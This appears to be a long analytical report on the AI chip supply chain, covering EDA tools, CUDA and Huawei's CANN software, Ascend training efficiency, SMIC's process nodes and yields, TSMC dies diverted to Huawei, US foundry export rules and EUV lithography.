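Huawei said in 2023 that it had developed tools with Chinese partners for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above. It has lacked normal access to American EDA suppliers for years, yet it has still designed several generations of chips for SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processes, including the Ascend 950. It may be using some combination of old licences, its own programs, Chinese products and unlicensed copies, but outsiders cannot tell how much it relies on each. Cambricon and Biren, two other Chinese designers of AI chips, are also on the Entity List and continue to release products.

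A renewed ban would therefore hit unlisted companies such as Alibaba hardest, because they still buy the software openly and have had less reason to prepare. EDA software meets the tests for a chokepoint better than anything else in this section. Few companies supply it, the US government has shown it can stop them, and replacing all of it at the most advanced processes would probably take many years.

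### From a line of Python to a kernel

Developers rarely program an AI chip directly. They write models in Python, usually with PyTorch, an open-source library that began at Meta. If their code multiplies two matrices, for example, PyTorch treats the multiplication as a standard step, called an operator, and looks up a kernel for it. A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip. A compiler can also merge several operators into one new kernel, so that the chip does not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

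On Nvidia chips, most of this happens in CUDA, which Nvidia launched in 2006 and has extended since. CUDA includes a programming language for kernels, a compiler, tools for finding errors, and libraries of ready-made kernels for common operations. Another Nvidia library, NCCL, exchanges data between chips.

Switching to another manufacturer's chips takes little work at the top of this stack. A model made only of common operators may need just a few changed words in its Python code, because PyTorch can look up the other manufacturer's kernels instead. Switching is harder when that manufacturer has not written the kernels a model needs, or has written them badly.

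A fast kernel has to suit the chip it runs on. To multiply large matrices, it cuts them into tiles small enough for the fast memory next to the arithmetic units. The best tile size and loading order depend on how much of that memory there is and how quickly data reach it. On an Nvidia chip, the programmer divides the work among thousands of threads, and the hardware switches to other threads when some are waiting for data. Huawei's Ascend chips have one unit for matrices, another for lists of numbers, and a third that moves data, and the programmer has to plan much of that movement. A CUDA kernel translated literally for Ascend may give the right answer but leave most of the chip idle.

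Most of the cost of switching is the same however many chips a company owns. Suppose moving a company's models to new chips takes 100 engineers one year and costs $50 million. A cloud company that buys 100,000 chips at $40,000 each spends $4 billion, so a 1.25% discount on the new chips would pay for the move. A company that buys 100 chips spends $4 million and would lose money on the move even if the new chips were free.

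### CANN, Triton and TileLang

Huawei first released CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, in 2018 and said in 2025 that it would make the software open source. CANN has its own kernel library, the AscendC language and the HCCL communication library, and an add-on connects it to PyTorch. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts the number of CANN developers at over four million, though such counts do not show how many write kernels.

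A developer can also use a language that works on several kinds of chip. In Triton, which OpenAI maintains, the programmer describes what to do with each tile and the compiler handles the details for the particular chip. TileLang, from Peking University, also uses tiles but gives the programmer more control over where data is stored in memory. Both have versions for Ascend.

A portable kernel will run on a new chip but may not run fast. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on training with Ascend 910C chips, compares four Triton kernels with versions rewritten in AscendC, which were 1.9 to 7.6 times as fast. The largest gains came from two kernels that rescale numbers between a model's layers. The Triton code had split their work into 4,096 small blocks, while the AscendC code used 48 and gave each core several rows at a time. Portable languages may therefore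 save more work in writing a correct kernel than in making it fast.

### How much of an Ascend chip's peak speed developers get

The usual measure of efficiency in training is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). It divides the arithmetic that the model strictly needs by the most that the chips could have done in the same time:

MFU = (6 × *N* × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak operations per second)

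Here *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so *N* is much smaller than their total number of weights.

The main published results for Ascend, with two for Nvidia chips, are as follows:

| Task | Chips | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a 718-billion-weight model from scratch | About 6,000 Ascend | 30.0% | *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) |
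| Further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion weights) | Ascend 910C, at least 1,000 | 34.2% | *SLAI T-Rex* |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 Nvidia H100 | 37% of 16-bit peak, 19% of 8-bit peak | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) |
| Training the Beam model from scratch | Nvidia B300 | 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) |

The chip count for the DeepSeek-V4-Pro run comes from *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026), which cites the Shenzhen government on what appears to be the same project. The count may be too high, because *SLAI T-Rex* seems to count each of the two dies in a 910C package separately. It lists 64 gigabytes of memory per 910C, half of what a complete package holds.

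In the table, utilisation is no lower for Ascend chips than for Nvidia's. This doesn't clearly support Epoch AI's expectation that Nvidia's better software will give it higher utilisation, although the models and methods differ too much for a strict comparison. The H100's utilisation also depends heavily on which peak is used. Its kernels performed 368 trillion operations a second, mostly with 8-bit numbers, which is a respectable share of the chip's 16-bit peak but a poor share of its 8-bit peak.

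A chip with a high MFU can also be slow. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training on a similar Huawei system, uses a peak of about 353 trillion operations a second per device. If the same peak applies to the DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, each device achieved about 120 trillion operations a second, a third of what an H100 achieved on DeepSeek-V3.

Slow chips are easier to keep busy, because they need less data per second. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's model, works out how much network bandwidth a chip needs to exchange data with experts on other chips without having to wait. The chip can hide this traffic behind its arithmetic if

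*C* / *B* ≤ 6*hd* / 3*h* = 2*d*

where *C* is its arithmetic speed and *B* its network bandwidth. Sending one token to one expert takes 6*hd* operations and 3*h* bytes of traffic, with *h* standing for the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and *d* for the width of the expert. In V4-Pro, 2*d* is 6,144, so each gigabyte a second of bandwidth supports 6.1 trillion operations a second.

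In Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, each 910C has a link of 400 gigabytes a second. By this formula, that supports about 2,500 trillion operations a second, more than three times the chip's peak. The link would still have ample capacity if the chip sent only 16-bit numbers. A B300 running at its 8-bit peak would need about 730 gigabytes a second, which its links within a rack can provide but its links to other racks cannot.

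The *SLAI T-Rex* team started from a public training recipe that reached only 11.7%. At that rate, the same work would have needed nearly three times as many chips. Before tuning, the devices spent 52% of their time on communication, largely because the engineers had to split the model into many small parts to fit the devices' limited memory. The team changed how it divided the model, moved some data to the general-purpose processors' memory, and rewrote kernels.

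Their measurements also show that the delays came from operations that were new in DeepSeek's model, while Huawei had optimised the standard ones well. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept its hardware well occupied, but DeepSeek's unusual attention mechanism, which uses only selected parts of the preceding text, did not. One kernel for this mechanism took 17% of the computing time, more than the most common matrix-multiplication kernel, and mostly moved data.

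All of the Ascend results come from successful projects, and Huawei took part in both of the Ascend projects in the table. Teams rarely publish an MFU for failed projects. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, could not complete a training run, and went back to Nvidia.

### Moving DeepSeek V4 to Ascend

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the company had given Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to optimise for the model, and Huawei said that its whole range of large Ascend systems could run V4 on launch day. DeepSeek's own report does not support the article's further claim that V4 was optimised for Huawei's CANN rather than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek's engineers tested their method of overlapping communication with computation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, where it made inference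 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives, but they published the CUDA version. They also still used CUDA as the standard for checking their work, designing their TileLang kernels so that these could match handwritten CUDA kernels to the last bit.

The model's design would have produced hundreds of small operators, and DeepSeek used TileLang to combine most of them into larger kernels. This makes the model easier to port, because a few large kernels are easier to replace than hundreds of small ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that most layers of that later model need only 15 kernels in prefill and 11 in decode.

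Even with launch-day support, V4 was not easy for others to run. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes setting up two versions of the smaller V4-Flash, one for text and one that also handles images, on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. Yu used the Ascend add-on for vLLM, a popular open-source program for inference. Both versions worked only after twelve changes to the add-on's source code. One error merged streams of numbers that should have stayed separate, corrupting the model's answers without causing a crash. Yu also turned off several features meant to increase speed.

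Even then, the chips occasionally stopped with memory errors that Yu could not trace, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The text version worked best with about four simultaneous request streams. With six, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed. Both versions eventually gave correct results, and Yu concluded that most of the project's cost came from engineering work rather than hardware.

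Yu tested one server with one version of the software, picked demanding models and ran no matching test on Nvidia chips. Some of the faults may since have disappeared. On 30 September DeepSeek published Ascend support for TileLang and for its main kernel and communication libraries. It keeps separate Ascend versions of two of them, DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication and DeepEP for traffic between experts, so it does not have a single codebase for both kinds of chip despite the shared language. On 2 December DeepSeek also released the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash to its own customers on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

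Analysts disagree about how good Huawei's software now is. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA, while Shan and Patel call the Ascend ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. The disagreement may largely reflect who is using the software. DeepSeek can write its own kernels and get help from Huawei's engineers, while Yu could use only what was public in July. DeepSeek has since made some of its work public, but this mainly helps people who want to run DeepSeek's models. A laboratory whose models use a different architecture will still need to write kernels, and training a model from scratch is a bigger task than running a finished one.

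### Does CUDA lock developers in?

Google's TPUs, which provide most of its compute, are the best evidence that a large company can do without CUDA. Google trains its Gemini models on them, using its own XLA compiler and a Python library called JAX. In October 2025 Anthropic, which also uses Nvidia and Amazon chips, agreed to use up to a million TPUs.

These companies buy enough chips to spread the cost of switching over many units, and they employ people who can write kernels. Smaller customers generally lack these advantages. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta to make PyTorch run better on TPUs, which suggests that many potential customers did not want to rewrite their code for JAX. The problem affects American chips as well as Chinese ones. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes custom kernels for running V4-Flash on AMD's MI250, released in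 2021. Much of the difficulty arose because the model stores most of its weights as 4-bit numbers, which the kernels had to unpack while running.

AI systems that write kernels could lower these costs for everyone. *SLAI T-Rex* describes an agent that repeatedly changes a kernel, compiles it, checks the result and measures the speed. It made 14 Triton kernels for Ascend about twice as fast on average, and one of them nearly 12 times as fast, but it sped up DeepSeek's complicated attention kernels by only 9–24%. *AscendCraft* (2026) has a model write in a simpler language, which a program translates into Ascend code. *ForgeTrain* (2026) uses AI to develop whole training programs for both H100 and Ascend chips, though its Ascend tests involved small models of 130 million and one billion weights.

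AI may still give CUDA some advantage, because models have been trained on far more public CUDA code than AscendC code. That advantage should shrink as models improve and as DeepSeek and others publish more Ascend code. An agent also needs access to the chips to test what it writes, and a kernel that passes its tests can still fail under heavy use, which is how many of the faults in Yu's project appeared.

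Companies can therefore overcome the CUDA barrier with money, skilled engineers and, increasingly, AI, and US policy affects how many try. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's software improved because leading AI companies kept finding weak points, which Nvidia then fixed. Export controls now push more Chinese work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, which could help Huawei improve its CANN software in the same way. But Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

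## Process nodes, yield and the foundries

Huawei can design good AI chips, but it relies mainly on SMIC to make them. SMIC fits about half as many transistors (the switches in a circuit) into a square millimetre as TSMC, has less capacity, and probably loses more of its dies to defects. In 2023 and 2024 Huawei got around these problems by obtaining TSMC dies through another Chinese company, and the United States has since written rules for foundries to prevent a repeat.

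### What "7 nm" means

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Foundries name most nodes in nanometres. Until the 1990s, the number roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that turns the current on and off. Gates later shrank more slowly, but companies kept cutting the number by about 30% per generation. In TSMC's 7 nm process, the closest wires are 40 nm apart from centre to centre.

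Wire spacing can also mislead as a measure of how advanced a process is. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies SMIC's newest process, N+3, in a Huawei phone processor and describes it as a refinement of SMIC's 7 nm technology. The closest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, compared with about 36 nm in laptop processors made with Intel's 18A, a process whose name suggests 1.8 nm. Yet N+3 trails 18A by 38% in transistor density, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*. Wire spacing mainly affects the height of a chip's standard circuits, while their width depends on the distance between gates. Intel also saves space by running the power wires along the back of the wafer.

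Transistor density is a better guide to what a designer can fit on a die. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre and N3P, the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, at 224 million. TSMC began mass production of a denser 2 nm process in late 2025. A foundry with a dense process may still have a low yield or too little capacity to make many wafers.

SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise density by about 20%, to 137 million transistors per square millimetre, and Huawei will probably use it for the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Nvidia's Feynman generation should arrive the same year on TSMC's A16 process, which moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, as Intel's 18A does. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack layers of logic in Feynman, two years before Huawei intends to do so in an Ascend chip. TSMC plans to have A14 in production by 2029, and SMIC will move on to N+5.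 Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's over this period.

### Printing fine lines with DUV machines

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it prints its finest patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines can print parallel lines as close as about 76 nm apart in one exposure. To print lines closer together, a fab has to build up the pattern in several rounds, a process called multipatterning.

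One common method of making closely spaced lines starts with lines 130 nm apart. The fab coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the original lines, each of which leaves two thin walls behind, doubling the number of lines and reducing the spacing to 65 nm. A second round reduces it to 32.5 nm, the spacing in SMIC's N+3 process. SMIC has not published its method, but a single doubling could not be enough, because one exposure on an immersion lithography machine can print lines no closer than about 76 nm, and halving that gives only 38 nm.

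This produces long unbroken lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them where a wire should end. The cuts may also be too close together for one exposure. A layer that takes one EUV exposure can therefore take four or more with DUV, plus extra deposition and etching.

A machine that exposes 240 wafers an hour completes only 60 an hour if the layer needs four exposures. Each wafer also spends longer in the factory. If an exposure and the steps that go with it take about a day, 20 extra exposures add almost three weeks to a process that already takes around three months.

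Each step can also spoil some dies, for example if a cut lands a few nanometres out of place. If 100 extra steps each ruin 0.1% of the dies, about 90% survive, but only 61% do if each step ruins 0.5%.

Chipmakers can still use DUV at 7 nm. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018, and SMIC's previous process, N+2, is reportedly a close copy of that technology, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. But Intel's 10 nm process, which used multipatterning to place wires 36 nm apart, reached high volume in 2019, about three years late. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, blamed much of the delay on the number of patterning steps.

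N+3 has even finer wires than Intel's 10 nm process. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared N+3 with TSMC's N6, which has a similar density but uses EUV for some layers. SemiAnalysis concluded that N+3 needs far more aggressive multipatterning and does not match N6 on maturity or cost. TechInsights expects "significant yield challenges", quoted in 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. Both firms worked from finished chips, so they could determine how SMIC built the circuit but not how many dies it discarded.

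How advanced a chip China can make depends partly on money. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, argue that an older ASML machine still on sale to China can make 7 nm-class chips and probably finer ones, if someone is willing to cover the cost of low output and yield. Epoch AI doubts that SMIC will get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm this decade.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

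Large dies suffer most from defects. If a wafer has *D* defects per square centimetre, a die of area *A* has *A* × *D* of them on average. If they fall at random, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that a die has none:

yield = exp(−*A* × *D*)

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an illustrative figure, not a measurement of SMIC's process), the yield would be 26%, or exp(−1.33), for the larger die and 45%, or exp(−0.8), for the smaller one.

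A wafer also holds more of the small dies, about 143 compared with 80. The table shows how many would work at different defect densities.

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 665 mm² | Working dies per wafer | Yield, 400 mm² | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 41 | 67% | 96 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 21 | 45% | 64 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3 | 14% | 19 |

At 0.2 defects, a wafer provides enough dies for 32 chips of the new size or 10 of the old. Each new chip has 60% as much logic silicon, but the wafer still yields 1.8 times as much working silicon as it would with the old dies. At 0.1 defects, the gain would be 1.4 times. Smaller dies are therefore most useful to a foundry with many defects, which helps explain why Huawei shrank its dies as it came to depend more on SMIC.

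The formula probably exaggerates the losses. Real defects tend to cluster, so several often hit the same die and leave others clean. Designers also include spare circuits. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 processor cores but uses only 132, so Nvidia can sell many dies with a defective core.

Smaller dies make packaging harder because manufacturers have to join more of them to get the same amount of silicon, and a mistake at that stage can waste working dies. Signals between dies also use more energy than signals within one. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) nevertheless presents small dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

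Yield also affects which products SMIC makes. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a phone processor of 100 square millimetres has a yield of 82%. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC gave a fairly small part of its advanced capacity to Ascend dies in 2025 because phone processors made better business sense.

Their conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own fabs. Based on the densities above and IDC's figure of 165,000 wafers a month, TSMC's 3 nm lines alone could produce more than five times as many transistors as all of SMIC's advanced lines in 2026, even before any difference in yield.

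### Taiwan

Nvidia, AMD and Google depend on TSMC for their AI chips, and most of TSMC's advanced fabs are on Taiwan's west coast, facing China. Samsung and Intel also have advanced processes, but moving a design to them is slow, and neither has enough spare capacity to replace TSMC.

The main danger is a conflict with China, which claims Taiwan as its territory. Taiwan imports almost all of its energy, including the gas that generates much of its electricity, and stores only enough gas for a couple of weeks. A blockade could therefore stop the fabs without damaging them. Earthquakes have been easier to manage. After a very strong one in April 2024, TSMC had most of its machines running again within a day.

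If China captured TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, it probably could not run them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. China could much more easily cut off other countries' supply of TSMC's chips. The United States would lose the most AI compute, since American companies buy most of TSMC's AI chips and China's access to them is already restricted.

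Taiwan's government has legal authority over TSMC, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its export control list. It could in principle also cut off American customers, but the threat would not be believable because Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons. The concentration of chip production at TSMC lets Washington use the company as a chokepoint against China, but it also leaves American companies exposed to a war or blockade.

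### New fabs in the United States and Japan

In May 2020, TSMC announced its first advanced American fab, in Arizona. Mass production on a 4 nm process began there in the last quarter of 2024, and Nvidia presented the fab's first Blackwell wafer in October 2025. TSMC originally planned for 20,000 wafers a month but does not publish the fab's output.

TSMC said in January 2026 that its second Arizona fab should start 3 nm production in the second half of 2027. In 2022 it said the first and second fabs together would make more than 600,000 wafers a year. That is about 50,000 a month, less than a third of IDC's figure for TSMC's 3 nm manufacturing. TSMC has since raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, which includes more fabs and its own packaging plants.

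Packaging is the weak point for now. Blackwell dies made in Arizona still need CoWoS packaging, which TSMC does in Taiwan. Amkor plans to begin packaging at a new Arizona plant in 2028. Until the United States has enough packaging capacity, a blockade of Taiwan would also halt production of AI chips that use dies made in Arizona.

Intel makes 18A chips in Arizona too, but so far mostly its own processors. Samsung is preparing a 2 nm fab in Texas.

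TSMC opened its fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in less time than its fab in Arizona, and production began in late 2024. The Kumamoto fab uses 12 to 28 nm processes, which suit image sensors and car chips but not leading AI chips. Its planned capacity is 55,000 wafers a month. In February 2026 TSMC told the Japanese government that it intended to make 3 nm chips at a second fab there.

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is trying to go straight to 2 nm with technology from IBM. It made its first working 2 nm transistors in Hokkaido in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysian design firms and Quest Global, from Singapore, have joined the company's group of partners. Rapidus still has to show that it can manufacture in volume with good yields.

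### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's Ascend processors, four years after the United States cut Huawei off from the foundry. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. The committee calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei. Sophgo denied in 2024 having any business relationship with Huawei.

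Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies in this way, enough for up to 1.45 million 910C chips. By these two estimates, the dies cost about $170 each. At the 26% yield calculated above, SMIC would have needed about 137,000 wafers to make as many dies, or three months of its entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025.

TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion and has stopped working with some other customers over similar concerns. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get chips from TSMC, including chips for network switches and a general-purpose server processor made at 5 nm. If so, SMIC also has more capacity for Ascend dies.

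A foundry can easily miss such a diversion. BIS notes that contracts may forbid the foundry to examine a customer's design files, and that a chip's performance is hard to work out from the files anyway. If another company packages the dies, the foundry may not learn what they are used in.

### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. The rule relies on the process used to make a chip, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors, which the foundry and the packaging company can count together. Both are harder to lie about than the chip's performance. BIS now presumes that any logic chip made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The original rule required a licence to export such a chip anywhere in the world, unless the foundry or packaging company could overcome the presumption.

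They could do so in three ways:

| What BIS accepts | After 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| BIS has approved the designer, or the designer is "authorised" | Still available |
| The foundry packages the chip outside China and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Not available for designers from listed countries |
| A packaging company approved by BIS gives the same attestation | Not available for designers from listed countries |

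The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly US-allied countries, has no Chinese parent and sends information to BIS through the foundry. Authorised status was meant to be temporary. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for seeking full approval from April to 31 December 2026. After that date, designers who apply can remain authorised for 180 days.

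To count transistors, the foundry multiplies the density of its process by the area of the die. TSMC's original 7 nm process has about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, so a 665-square-millimetre die counts as roughly 60 billion, twice the 30 billion limit. At N3P's density, a die reaches the limit at 134 square millimetres. The count covers the whole package, so splitting a large chip into small dies does not avoid the limit if the customer declares them all. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

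For over a year it was unclear whether the due diligence rule still applied. Its worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of export controls that BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, asked BIS to confirm that foundries still had to follow the due diligence rule. To his knowledge, TSMC and others were still following it.

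BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on remote access to AI chips, formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule keeps the presumption for foundries but makes it harder to overcome. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that transistor counts no longer help overcome the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up firms in Southeast Asia to order chips just under the transistor limit.

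Honest small designers in those five countries will need BIS approval to use an advanced foundry as easily as they did before. This could affect the Malaysian firms that hope to work with Rapidus. South Korean companies may also lose orders, since Samsung and five smaller Korean firms are among the 24 packaging companies whose attestations BIS accepted.

Chinese designers cannot become approved or authorised, so a foundry now appears to need a licence for any logic chip of 16 nm or below that it makes for them. That would include phone processors, which usually have well under 30 billion transistors. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that Xiaomi and Oppo had their phone processors made at TSMC, which reduced demand on SMIC. If BIS refuses licences for these chips, Chinese phone makers may turn to SMIC and compete with Huawei for the wafers it uses to make Ascend chips.

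## The machines that make chips

SMIC makes its best chips with imported machines and could not replace some of those machines if they broke down. Chinese companies now sell deposition and etching machines in large numbers, but they have only just begun to deliver immersion lithography machines, the most advanced kind of DUV machine. China's one known EUV machine has not yet made a working chip.

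### From tin droplets to a printed wafer

An EUV machine makes extreme ultraviolet light from molten tin. A nozzle releases 50,000 droplets a second, each narrower than a human hair, into a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each droplet and a much stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) puts the plasma's temperature at 200,000 °C. The plasma gives off the ultraviolet light, which a curved mirror collects. The light has to travel in a vacuum because air absorbs it.

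More mirrors direct the light onto the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip at four times its final size. An EUV mask is a mirror with absorbing material wherever the wafer should stay dark, whereas DUV light shines through its masks. Further mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the photoresist. Engineers call the machines scanners because the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, so that a narrow strip of light sweeps across the whole pattern.

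Each mirror has dozens of very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, and every boundary between them reflects a little light. Together, the layers reflect about 70% of the light that reaches the mirror. After eleven reflections, about 2% (0.7¹¹) is left. Mirrors that reflected 65% would leave less than 1%, so each exposure would take more than twice as long. A rival with slightly worse mirrors could print equally fine lines and still be too slow for a chip factory.

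### How fine a line each machine can print

The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure, in a row of equally wide lines and gaps, is

*CD* = *k*₁ × *λ* / *NA*

*CD* stands for critical dimension and *λ* for the wavelength of the light. *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The factor *k*₁ covers the rest of the process, including the mask design, the angle of the light and the photoresist. Engineers have worked for decades to lower *k*₁, but it cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure.

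| Machine | *λ* | *NA* | *k*₁ | Narrowest line | Closest spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.265 | 38 nm | 76 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 nm | 26 nm |
| High-NA EUV, the newest type | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.33 | 8 nm | 16 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light in immersion machines, but EUV optics have only a quarter of the numerical aperture, so *λ*/*NA* improves by a factor of 3.5. Immersion machines reach their high aperture by filling the gap between the last lens and the wafer with water, which bends light more than air does. EUV optics cannot use water, and their mirrors reflect well only when the light hits them almost head-on.

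Even at the lowest possible *k*₁, an immersion machine could not print lines narrower than about 36 nm in one exposure. Better DUV machines can be faster and more accurate, but SMIC would still need multipatterning for wires 32.5 nm apart, which an EUV machine can print directly.

### Why only ASML sells EUV machines

ASML shipped its first EUV machine for high-volume production in 2017, twenty years after a group of companies formed a consortium to develop the technology. The AI Futures Project, in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, describes well over a decade of expensive work before the machines could earn money. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for this work by investing in ASML. Nikon also built EUV test machines, but neither it nor Canon brought an EUV machine to market.

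An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. Much of the difficulty is in integrating the parts, because a tiny vibration in one can ruin the work of all the others. Wang Yangyuan, a co-founder of SMIC, has nonetheless called ASML "merely the integrator", according to Tom's Hardware.

Zeiss's mirror-making subsidiary works exclusively with ASML, whose contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to other firms. Trumpf, a German company, builds the carbon dioxide laser that hits the tin. ASML bought Cymer, a light-source maker in San Diego, in 2013 and still develops EUV sources there. A competitor would need an equivalent of each, and ASML depends on them just as heavily. Because the light-source business is in California, the US government has authority over an essential part of the machine.

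ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025, expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and aims for more than 80 in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). The most advanced EUV machines cost over $200 million each, while an immersion machine costs nearly $90 million, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML in 2026 that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. The company's records show 314 machines in operation and 26 retired, none of them in mainland China, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026). A stolen machine would be hard to run without ASML's engineers and spare parts.

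### Deposition, etching and inspection

Deposition machines build up films in several ways. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react on the hot wafer and leave a solid layer. Atomic layer deposition lets in the gases one at a time, so each cycle adds only about 0.1 nm. A 3 nm film takes about 30 cycles, but it is equally thick everywhere, even on the walls of a deep trench. ASM International, a Dutch company that co-founded ASML in 1984, leads in this method, while Applied Materials sells the widest range of deposition machines.

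Most etching machines also use plasma. An electric field pulls the plasma's charged particles straight down onto the wafer, which gives the holes vertical sides. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron are especially strong in etching, and Tokyo Electron also makes most of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it.

KLA, a California company, leads in inspection and measurement machines. These compare neighbouring dies to find defects and check how well each layer lines up with the one below. A factory that catches a faulty step the same day loses one day's wafers, but if it finds the fault only when it tests the finished chips, it may lose three months' worth.

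### Keeping an installed machine running

A ban on selling machines stops a factory from expanding, but its existing production is also at risk if the ban covers servicing. Service and upgrades accounted for €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, according to the technology site i-SCOOP.

ASML and Tokyo Electron station engineers at their customers' factories full time. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes them calibrating machines, doing preventive maintenance and replacing parts. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, for instance, and the replacement usually comes from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. The makers also supply software updates. TrendForce doubts that other companies could fully replace the makers' precision parts, proprietary software and process settings.

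Without this help, output would probably fall gradually. Focus and alignment would drift, and more dies would fail. Lasers, pumps and sensors would then break, and factories would take some machines apart to repair others. If 5% of the working machines broke down each month (an illustrative rate) and none were repaired, 54% would still work after a year. If Chinese engineers repaired half of the machines that broke down each month, 74% would still work.

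Some experts expect a much faster collapse. ChinaTalk cites a view that all the machines would be inoperable within a year. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that unserviced machines might stop working by 2025. Neither prediction has really been tested, because ASML can still service its machines in China.

US rules already prevent Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories, yet SMIC has brought its N+3 process into production. This is some evidence that China can make advanced chips without service from the machines' makers, but lithography machines are harder to maintain and China has fewer substitutes for them.

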